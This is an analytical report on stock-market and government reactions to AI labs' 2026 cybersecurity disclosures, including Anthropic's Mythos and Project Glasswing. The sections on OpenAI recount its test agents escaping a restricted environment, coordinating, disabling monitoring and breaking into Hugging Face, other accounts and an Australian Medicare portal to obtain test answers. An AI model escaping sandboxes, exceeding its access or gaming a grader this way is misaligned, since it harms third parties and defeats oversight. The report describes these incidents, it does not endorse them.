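Selling continued on Monday 23 February. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell nearly 10% and the iShares cybersecurity fund fell 5%. Monday's losses are harder to interpret because IBM and other vendors of older software also fell that day, after Anthropic published material on COBOL. Investors may have been selling anything they thought Anthropic might replace, as they had in the software sell-off earlier that month.

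OpenAI had introduced a similar tool, Aardvark, about four months before Claude Code Security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Analysts at Bank of America thought that Claude Code Security mainly challenged code-scanning companies such as JFrog and GitLab. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also distinguishes code scanning from other kinds of security. Claude Code Security examines code before anyone runs it, whereas CrowdStrike watches for intruders on running systems and Okta controls who can log in.

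CSIS concludes that the market overreacted and cites the rebound over the following days as evidence. The rebound is weaker support than the argument about products, since prices can recover for many reasons.

### The leaked warning in March

On Thursday 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left about 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. The files were in the system Anthropic uses to publish its website (Sharecast News, 2026), and one was a draft blog post about an unreleased model. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft as calling the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also warned of "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" and of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic confirmed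 that it was testing a new model.

Cybersecurity shares fell on Friday 27 March. According to CNBC figures relayed by the news site NCT, the iShares cybersecurity fund lost 4.5%, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and SentinelOne each lost about 6%, and Tenable lost 9%. Nolan later gave a range of 5% to 11% for seven companies. The S&P 500 fell by 1.7% that day as investors worried about the war with Iran, according to the Associated Press (2026). The wider market's fall was therefore around a third the size of the iShares fund's.

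The press disagreed about the cause of the fall. Bloomberg, according to Maliarenko and Saifutdinova of the financial news site Oninvest, linked it to reports that hackers could use the model to get past existing defences. Nolan of Fortune attributed the same fall to fear that capable models would undermine demand for traditional security products.

### The official warning in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April, and Fortune published its report at 2:00 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread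 and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

Anthropic announced a plan for defence alongside this warning. It would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but through Project Glasswing it gave access to launch partners including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so that they could find and repair flaws first. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

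Reporters linked this announcement to a fall in software and cybersecurity stocks two days later, on Thursday 9 April. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists closing losses of 11.4% for Zscaler, 8.6% for Cloudflare, 7.5% for CrowdStrike, 5.4% for SentinelOne and 3.9% for Palo Alto Networks, on a day when the broad market rose. The S&P 500's software index was down 2.6% during trading, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026).

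According to Reuters, the fall was delayed because hopes for a ceasefire between the United States and Iran lifted share prices on Wednesday and kept worries about AI in the background until the truce began to look fragile. This is plausible, but a similar explanation could connect almost any fall to an earlier announcement. An event window of [-1,+1] around 7 April would have ended on Wednesday and missed Thursday's fall.

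Software companies had other bad news on Thursday. *Software stocks selloff* (2026) mentions a new AI model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building AI agents, and comments by the short seller Michael Burry. The brokerage BTIG downgraded Zscaler, which had the largest loss among the security companies. Reuters changed the emphasis of its story during the day. An early version, *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026), opened with Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, while the later version opened with the return of older fears about AI and software.

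### Competition or attacks

If investors feared competition, the tool that repairs code should have hurt security companies at least as much as the leaked warning about the model did. If they feared attacks, the warning should have done much more damage. The table compares the two days using the Global X fund, because figures for it are available on both.

| | 20 February, raw | 20 February, minus S&P 500 | 27 March, raw | 27 March, minus S&P 500 |
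|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global X fund | −4.9% | −5.6% | −6.1% | −4.4% |
| CrowdStrike | −8% | −8.7% | −6% | −4.3% |
| Okta | −9.2% | −9.9% | −7% | −5.3% |
| Zscaler | −5.5% | −6.2% | −6% | −4.3% |

Some of the March figures come from reports written during trading, so the comparison is approximate, but once the market's return is subtracted, all four fell further after the defensive tool than after the leaked warning. If we assume, as a rough estimate, that a security fund has the 1.9% standard error calculated earlier for ten correlated shares, the Global X fund's t-value is about −2.9 in February and −2.3 in March. The iShares fund's adjusted loss in March was only 2.8%, for a t-value of −1.5. The war made markets unusually turbulent that month, so the true t-values for March are even closer to zero.

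This comparison favours the competition explanation but does not settle the question, because investors had different expectations before the two announcements. By the end of March, the Global X fund had lost more than 20% since the start of the year. If investors had already allowed for AI that was good at finding flaws, they learned less from the leak. Claude Code Security may also have made some of them worry about attacks, since attackers can use the same ability to find flaws. But investors would have had to look past the obvious meaning of a product launch, and Anthropic's February announcement gave them a much simpler reason to sell JFrog, which was the prospect of competition.

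Differences between companies provide a second test, because competition should do the most damage to companies whose products resemble what the AI does. In February, JFrog lost about three times as much as CrowdStrike, which Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* calls the clearest signal in the sell-off. In March, Tenable, which sells software for finding and managing flaws, lost more than CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks. The investment bank Berenberg had named Tenable as one of the few companies at risk.

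Other losses are harder to explain. Okta and SailPoint manage logins, which Claude Code Security does not do, yet both fell by more than 9% on 20 February. Berenberg estimated that the security of code under development made up about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. If value is proportional to sales, losing all of that business to AI would have reduced the industry's value by only about 1.2%, but the fund fell by 4.9%. Investors must have either expected AI to move into other kinds of security work or sold the whole group without distinguishing between companies. Dennis Dick, a trader, called the February fall "a mini-flash crash on a headline" (Bloomberg, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Security Tool as Cybersecurity Stocks Fall*).

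The attack explanation also has a logical problem, because people usually spend more on protection when threats grow. A dangerous model should therefore help security companies unless customers decide that their products no longer work. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager whose funds hold several of these shares, made this objection on the day of the leak. (Maliarenko and Saifutdinova's translated article spells his name Taigai.) *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Stephens likewise thought Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security.

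April's losses spread well beyond security companies. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, fell by 11.8%, more than any security company on CRN's list, and Adobe, Workday and Intuit also fell. Fear of competition from AI explains these wider losses better than fear that security products will fail. But Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Reuters that Mythos showed both how weak existing software is and how fast AI is advancing against older software companies. A company whose products are full of undiscovered flaws may face repair costs and angry customers even if AI never competes with it.

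### The leak compared with the planned release

The March warning became public through a leak, so the price reaction does not reflect any choice by Anthropic about timing or accompanying news. A company that plans an announcement can wait for a calm market or release good news alongside it, which can affect how the price reacts. The leak came near the end of the market's fifth straight losing week, when a company would have been unlikely to choose to publish.

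The planned announcement in April was more reassuring to investors than the leaked draft. The draft mentioned a plan to help security companies prepare, but the announcement named partners, committed money and withheld the model from the public. The partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which made them look like allies of Anthropic.

Being launch partners did not visibly protect CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. On 9 April, CrowdStrike's shares fell more than those of its competitor SentinelOne, which was not a named partner. Palo Alto Networks fell less than either. Cloudflare and Zscaler, also not launch partners, fell more than all three, but Zscaler had been downgraded, and Cloudflare had also fallen slightly more than CrowdStrike on 20 February. Comparing five companies on one day could reveal a benefit of partnership only if it were very large.

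The two events also can't show whether a warning does less damage when it comes with help for defenders. The planned release came twelve days after the leak, when investors already knew the main point, so a smaller reaction was likely whatever Anthropic announced alongside it. The reaction that did come was late and mixed with other news.

Anthropic stated on 7 April that many partners had been using the model for several weeks, so employees at some of the companies whose shares fell may have known of its abilities before the leak. Nolan cites an Axios report that Anthropic had also privately warned senior government officials. Neither 27 March nor 7 April is therefore a reliable date for when the news first arrived, although there is no sign that anyone traded on it earlier.

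### CrowdStrike's results in June

CrowdStrike reported its quarterly results on Wednesday 3 June. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, described "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries" after the launch of Project Glasswing, and said customers mainly wanted to know whether they were protected. CrowdStrike's shares fell 7% the next day, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026), published at 1:21 p.m. Eastern time. Palo Alto Networks fell 3.3% and Netskope fell 16.3%.

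The fall was an ordinary reaction to earnings, not a sign that investors had turned against security companies, and it is less informative than the rise before it. CrowdStrike's share price had risen by about 90% since its previous results in March, to more than 130 times the profit that analysts expected over the next year. At that price, investors were already counting on very strong demand, and the company's forecasts did not exceed their hopes. Some analysts also thought shareholders were taking profits.

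That rise was far larger than the earlier losses. CrowdStrike's shares fell by nearly 17% in the three trading sessions to 24 February and needed a gain of about 20% to recover. If CrowdStrike has the 2.5% daily residual assumed earlier for a security share, its unexplained moves over 60 trading days would typically add up to about 19%, so chance is a poor explanation for a rise of 90%. But Mythos was not the only news in those three months. Hackers broke into the data-labelling firm Mercor and the software company Vercel in April, which Ramaswamy's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* cited as a reason to buy. Kurtz also had an interest in telling investors that AI increased demand for his products.

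Reuters described a shift from fear that AI would replace security tools to a belief that it would make customers buy more of them. This supports the analysts who called the March fall a mistake, but it does not prove that investors could have known that at the time. By June investors had seen customers respond. In March, AI might still have taken business from CrowdStrike or brought it new customers, and a lower share price was reasonable if a loss of business seemed likely enough.

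The later gains are clearer evidence against the attack explanation. If customers had decided that existing products could not stop AI-assisted attacks, they would not have rushed to ask CrowdStrike for protection. Investors seem to have still held the new view in December 2026, when the same group of shares rose on news that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography.

CrowdStrike's shareholders lost money on the day of the leak, but those who kept their shares until June had gained far more than they lost. The first-day change in other companies' share prices is therefore a poor guide for a lab trying to judge how a warning affects those companies.

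### What Project Glasswing achieved

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software flaws to examine whether giving defenders a head start made software safer, which share prices cannot show. It covers 13 organisations with access: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk compares them with two groups. The main one is 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models. The other is 26 large firms from outside China. Some of these may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project on 2 June, so that comparison stops at the end of May. The difference-in-differences method measures how much more the number of disclosed flaws changed at the organisations with access than at the comparison firms. It assumes that both would have followed the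 same trend without Mythos.

Disclosures by the organisations with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per organisation each month. The increase was largest for the flaws that could do the most damage. A published flaw helps attackers until someone repairs it, and suppliers repaired reported flaws about as quickly as before. The estimated rise is only about 40%, and less certain, relative to the large non-Chinese firms, though that comparison covers just the first two months of access.

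Mosk also estimates that disclosed flaws became less likely to be zero-days, which the study defines as flaws that attackers are already exploiting when they become public. The probability fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones.

The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, so the decline does not mean that Mythos prevented most such attacks. Before the launch, the 13 organisations together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, of which about four, or 1.1%, were zero-days. If each then discloses 36 more a month, the total rises to nearly 850, and the same four zero-days make up only 0.5%. In this example, the probability that a disclosed flaw is a zero-day falls by about 55% even though no attacks are stopped. Mosk calls this effect dilution and describes the estimated decline as suggestive, because only 13 organisations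 have access and exploited flaws are rare.

The count might still fall later, because attackers probably prepared many of the zero-days seen in 2026 before the launch. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on these organisations, but not a moderate change in either direction. So far, the study shows that defenders with access found many more flaws, and there is no evidence that attackers exploited the additional ones. Attackers did not have Mythos during this period, so the results cannot show what would have happened after an unrestricted release.

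### Anthropic's own reward or penalty

Anthropic was still private, so these price moves don't measure how the warning affected its value. Between its February and May financing rounds, its valuation rose about two and a half times, but its annualised revenue more than tripled. Investors therefore paid about 27 times revenue before the leak and the announcement, and about 20 times afterwards.

Neither that decline nor the higher valuation shows whether investors penalized or rewarded Anthropic for the disclosure. Investors often pay less per dollar of revenue as a fast-growing company gets larger, because less of its growth is still to come. Mythos may have attracted customers by demonstrating what Anthropic could build, but the restricted release kept the company from selling its best model to everyone. Regulation, competition and the supply of computing power also affected what investors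 would pay.

An investor who sold JFrog because Claude might take its customers had reason to value Anthropic more highly. If the competition explanation is right, the security companies' shares fell partly because investors expected Anthropic to gain sales, which gave Anthropic no reason to regret the disclosure.

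## OpenAI's report that its agents broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos also advertised a product, but OpenAI had less to gain when it announced on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken into another company. During an internal test of hacking skills, the models escaped from a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing a later lawsuit and a statement by Hugging Face, reports that about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

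OpenAI was not publicly traded, and nobody seems to have estimated abnormal returns for the companies connected with it. All the share price figures for this episode are raw price changes.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. The company had informed the police but did not know which model was behind the attack. KQED noted that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

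An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July. Staff linked the alert to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". It named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and mentioned a more capable unreleased one. It didn't name the maker of the software the models had used to reach the internet.

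Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But others, including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted to know much more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In the bullet points, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using login details that someone had left exposed. It identified the software as Artifactory, made by JFrog, and said that it had locked away the unreleased model, a research prototype.

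The full technical report followed on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent review the same day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's discovery was.

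OpenAI also revised its explanation of the attack. In July it wrote that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed and continued because they wrongly assumed the grading system would also check how they got it. An early statement can therefore mislead even when the company is trying to be open.

Hugging Face published a detailed account 12 days after its first notice, while OpenAI took 36 days. But Hugging Face was the victim and only had to explain an attack on its own systems. OpenAI had to review months of training and testing, and whatever it found could be used against it.

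The review uncovered other cases. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In a lawsuit a month later, California put the number published at 27 and alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If that is right, about two thirds remained unpublished. Some of those may have been minor or still under investigation, so this alone does not prove that OpenAI was hiding them.

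### SoftBank, Microsoft and the size of a stake

News outlets do not appear to have reported any reaction in SoftBank's shares on 22 July, the first trading day after OpenAI's statement. This is weak evidence that there was no reaction, because SoftBank's ordinary price swings could hide one.

The Chinese business press reported falls in SoftBank's shares before and after that date. They were down more than 6% in early trading on 17 July, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银集团跌逾6%* (2026), when nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its models were responsible. They were down more than 5% on 24 July, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价跌超5%* (2026), but the whole Japanese market opened lower that day. The newspaper's other headlines reported new US tariffs and a loss of nearly $800 billion in the value of seven US technology giants. A week later SoftBank rose 14%, for which 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价上涨14%* (2026)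 gives no reason. Someone could therefore choose 24 July to argue that the market penalised the disclosure, or 31 July to argue that it rewarded it.

Even a large fall in OpenAI's value might not be visible in the share price of a company that owns part of it, as the earlier estimate for Microsoft showed. If nothing else changes, the owner's return is the holding's return multiplied by the holding's share of the owner's value, so a 10% fall in a holding worth 5% of the owner's value lowers that value by only 0.5%. The table applies this calculation to a 10% fall in OpenAI's value, using its March valuation.

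| Owner | Stake as share of owner's value | Effect on owner | Assumed unexplained daily move | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company with a small stake | 5% | −0.5% | 1.5% | −0.3 |
| Microsoft | 8% | −0.8% | 1.5% | −0.5 |
| SoftBank | 57% | −5.7% | 4% | −1.4 |

The Microsoft row repeats the earlier estimate. 证券时报's *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026) puts SoftBank's market value on 7 August at 30.9 trillion yen, or about $194 billion at the exchange rate in Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026). The 57% is slightly too high for July, because SoftBank had not yet paid the last $10 billion for its stake. The 4% daily move is a guess, but SoftBank rose or fell by about 5% or more on at least ten days between February and July, according to 每日经济新闻's headlines.

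SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, unlike Microsoft's, is large enough for a fall in OpenAI's value to have a meaningful effect on its share price, but SoftBank's shares are too volatile to distinguish that effect from their usual swings. If OpenAI had lost $100 billion, or 12% of its value, SoftBank's t-value would have been only about −1.7.

The lack of press reports of a fall in SoftBank's shares on 22 July suggests a rough limit on OpenAI's loss that day. The press reported a 5% fall on 24 July, so it would probably have reported a similar one two days earlier. A 5% fall in SoftBank corresponds to a loss of about 9% in OpenAI's value, so a much larger loss is unlikely unless other news supported SoftBank's shares.

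SoftBank's shares do appear to respond to some news about OpenAI. They fell 13% on 26 June after reports that OpenAI's stock market listing would be delayed, although News On Japan's *Nikkei Tumbles As AI Rally Reverses* shows that the Nikkei index also lost 4.15% that day. Subtracting the index's fall leaves about −9%, with a t-value of −2.2 on the same assumption. Investors may have cared more about when they could sell OpenAI shares than about what its agents had done. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the June case is known only because the price moved, while the July case was chosen for the disclosure.

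OpenAI's private valuation doesn't show how investors reacted to the incident either, because the March figure predates it by four months. SoftBank reported in August that the value of its stake had not changed since March, but those accounts ended on 30 June, before the incident. SoftBank's October payment fulfilled an earlier commitment, so it did not reflect a new judgement of OpenAI's value.

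On 5 August, two weeks after the disclosure, banks including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan signed a $10 billion loan to SoftBank secured on its OpenAI shares. The banks were evidently still willing to accept those shares as security. But SoftBank guaranteed the loan and must provide cash or repay early if the shares lose much of their value, so the banks could have signed even if they were quite worried about OpenAI.

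### JFrog and the security companies

The clearest share price reaction was at JFrog, which OpenAI had not named. Its shares fell 7.95% on 22 July, after an analyst at the brokerage Raymond James suggested that the unnamed software might be JFrog's (Asuncion, 2026, *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day*). The analyst still thought the incident would do JFrog little damage.

If the market was flat and JFrog has the 2.5% daily residual assumed earlier for a security share, the t-value of its fall is −3.2. JFrog is probably more volatile than that, since it lost nearly 25% in one day in February and gained 24% on its May results. With a 4% residual, the t-value would be −2.0. Morgan Stanley had also downgraded the shares the day before because it considered them expensive. The disclosure is a likely cause of the fall, but the downgrade may have contributed.

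OpenAI had a good reason not to name the supplier before the flaw was repaired, because attackers could have used the information. But its silence seems to have hurt JFrog's shareholders, who had to guess which supplier was involved. JFrog did not blame OpenAI. In an update on 5 August, JFrog (2026) praised OpenAI's openness after OpenAI staff presented the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. JFrog had reason to be polite, because the two companies had been repairing the flaws together.

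Security companies' shares rose, but too late to be a reaction to the disclosure itself. On 10 August, CrowdStrike gained 5.28% and Palo Alto Networks 4.90%, and both reached record highs. The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* linked the gains to analysts' notes from Black Hat, where researchers had discussed the Hugging Face break-in. Barchart connected a rise in Palo Alto Networks' shares to a series of incidents with AI agents, including some that the UK's AI Security Institute had found in tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

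The direction fits investors' more favourable view of these companies since Mythos. CrowdStrike also gained work from the incident as one of OpenAI's advisers.

### Penalties from governments

Governments responded more visibly than the markets did. On 4 August a group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve documents. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) argued that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record". Much of that record came from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

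California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

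It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counted as one, it would be $5 billion, or about 0.6% of the March valuation. Court orders that slowed research could cost OpenAI more than either penalty.

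OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, so some of the hostility had other causes.

The Australian case began earlier but became public later. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI said no patient records were involved (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). Documents released by the government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, allow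 a comparison of the two disclosures.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | From 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | By 24 September |

OpenAI waited one day to tell Hugging Face and at least 29 days to tell Australia. It emailed a government agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The government informed the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

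The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, so directly, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The breach led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

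OpenAI may have disclosed faster in July because the break-in was more serious. It found the Medicare breach only during a review of billions of past agent runs. But it also had less choice in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in the police and forensic specialists, whereas the Australian agency had not noticed the Medicare breach. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, but if OpenAI was faster because it had less choice, that would mean it discloses fastest when someone else is about to find out.

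### Incident, delay or candour

The effect of these penalties on future disclosures depends on what they punish. If they punish the incident, labs have a reason to build better safeguards, which is presumably what the states want. OpenAI did tighten its controls and delay some training of its most advanced models. But a lab that has already had an incident can avoid such a penalty if it keeps quiet and nobody finds out.

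A penalty for delay can counter the temptation to stay silent, but it may have to be large. Suppose a hidden incident has a one in four chance of being discovered, and that it costs the lab the same amount whenever it becomes known. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the extra penalty for hiding the incident is more than three times the cost of the incident itself. If the chance of discovery is nine in ten, as it may have been with Hugging Face, an extra penalty of about a ninth of that cost is enough. The Australian breach was closer to the first situation, and the prime minister's anger is the clearest case of a government punishing delay. It is hard to judge whether a public rebuke and a possible new law add up to a large enough penalty.

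The evidence that governments punish candour is mixed. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's report that agents had disabled its monitoring, and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that the next report should be shorter and vaguer. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for saying too little. Publishing all 80 or more incidents would have weakened that criticism, but it would also have given the state more material for its case about safeguards.

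California had also served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, so keeping the incidents out of public reports would not necessarily have kept them from the state. This makes silence less attractive for a lab already under investigation. But a lab that no one suspects has no subpoena to answer, and it can read in the complaint how a state used OpenAI's published research against OpenAI.

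## Calls from AI company heads to slow development, September to November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development in a September 2026 essay, and gave OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as one of his two reasons. The essay announced no new dangerous capability, but investors could learn from it that someone with a close view of unreleased models thought progress was too fast to be safe.

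More warnings followed in November, just after Anthropic's shares began trading. Nobody appears to have estimated abnormal returns for any of these events, so the figures are raw price moves unless an adjustment is mentioned.

### The September essay and Monday's trading

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the way OpenAI's agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had requested. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions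 of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the labs were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, which would need government support. The third step was to seek coordination with authoritarian states. In the essay, Amodei did not call for a halt to training.

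OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the call (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). By Monday morning it was "gaining traction" among the heads of the largest AI companies (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

The table shows how share prices moved on Monday 14 September. The closing prices come from *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) and *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the Wall Street Journal. The morning prices come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

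| | Raw change | Measured at |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Close |
| Micron and Sandisk | about −5% | Close |
| AMD | −4% | Close |
| Nvidia | −3.3% | Close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning |
| Fortinet | +9.0% | Close |
| Okta | +12.0% | Close |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13.1% | Close |
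| CrowdStrike | +13.9% | Close |
| SailPoint | +15.3% | Close |

A fund tracking the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by only 0.5%, so the general market explains little of these moves. If the chip index's typical unexplained daily move is 2%, its adjusted fall of 5.4% has a t-value of −2.7. CrowdStrike's t-value is about 3.6 even if its typical unexplained daily move is 4%. A large software fund beat a large chip fund by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record.

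The essay appeared while US exchanges were closed, so American investors could first respond on Monday. But Monday's prices also reflected other news since Friday. Roytburg mentions that oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates usually hurt software companies too, because they reduce the present value of distant profits. Since software shares rose, interest rates are a poor explanation for why software and chip shares moved in opposite directions, though they may have worsened the chip companies' losses.

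### Why a slowdown would hurt suppliers

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres if AI keeps improving exponentially. If progress slows, they can stop building and earn money from the data centres they already have. Their spending would fall while their revenue continued to grow, leaving them with more cash. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Chip companies' revenue comes from their customers' spending, so news of a slowdown can lower Nvidia's share price and raise Microsoft's.

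However, nobody had cancelled an order. Baystreet.ca's *Why Cybersecurity Stocks Soared, AI Soured* pointed out that companies could slow AI development without buying less hardware, yet shares also fell in makers of optical network parts and in the data-centre operators CoreWeave and Nebius. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced that it would stop training models. Anthropic had taken only one step, admitting outside evaluators, and this does not require it to buy fewer chips.

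Investors who sold chip shares because of the essay were therefore betting on what governments and labs might do later. The size of that bet depends on how likely a binding slowdown is and how much it would cost. As a rough approximation:

fall in price = increase in the probability of a slowdown × loss of value if it happens

Suppose a binding slowdown would reduce the value of chip companies by 40%. An adjusted fall of 5.4% then means that investors raised their estimate of its probability by about 13.5 percentage points. If a slowdown would reduce their value by only 20%, the same fall means that investors raised their estimate by 27 points. Both cases produce the same fall, so the share price alone is not enough to determine which is right.

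This calculation leaves out the danger itself. An investor who expects Congress to restrict AI should sell Nvidia even if they think AI is harmless. Someone who fears a catastrophe but expects nobody to act doesn't have that reason to sell. Monday's fall in chip shares is therefore better evidence of what investors expected from policy than of how dangerous they thought AI was.

The small fall in the broad market does not show that investors dismissed the danger either. Even certain damage of $300 billion, borne entirely by US listed companies, would be less than 1% of their combined value.

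Any market response to the danger is most likely to appear in cybersecurity shares. According to 정, the investment bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if model development slowed. That explains why security shares might hold steady while chip shares fell, but not why several security shares rose by more than 12% in a day.

Investors may have expected customers to buy more protection after Amodei's warning about cyberattacks, or expected a slowdown to give security companies more time before AI could replace their products. The second explanation fits the share prices of Okta and SailPoint, which each lost more than 9% when Anthropic launched its code-scanning tool in February and gained at least 12% in September. If the chip fund fell as much as the chip index, the software fund must have risen by about 5%. Delayed competition from AI could explain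 a gain of that size across the software industry. The security companies' much larger gains suggest that investors also expected more demand for protection, but these figures don't separate the two effects precisely.

### The Axios report of 24 November

By November, investors could trade Anthropic's own shares, but the company had listed during a long fall in AI shares. The sell-off began in August and accelerated on 17 November, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*. On 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading, global shares were heading for their longest losing streak in more than three years. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, lists several worries, including Nvidia's role in supporting the AI industry and the chance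 that the Democrats' election victory would make data centres harder to approve.

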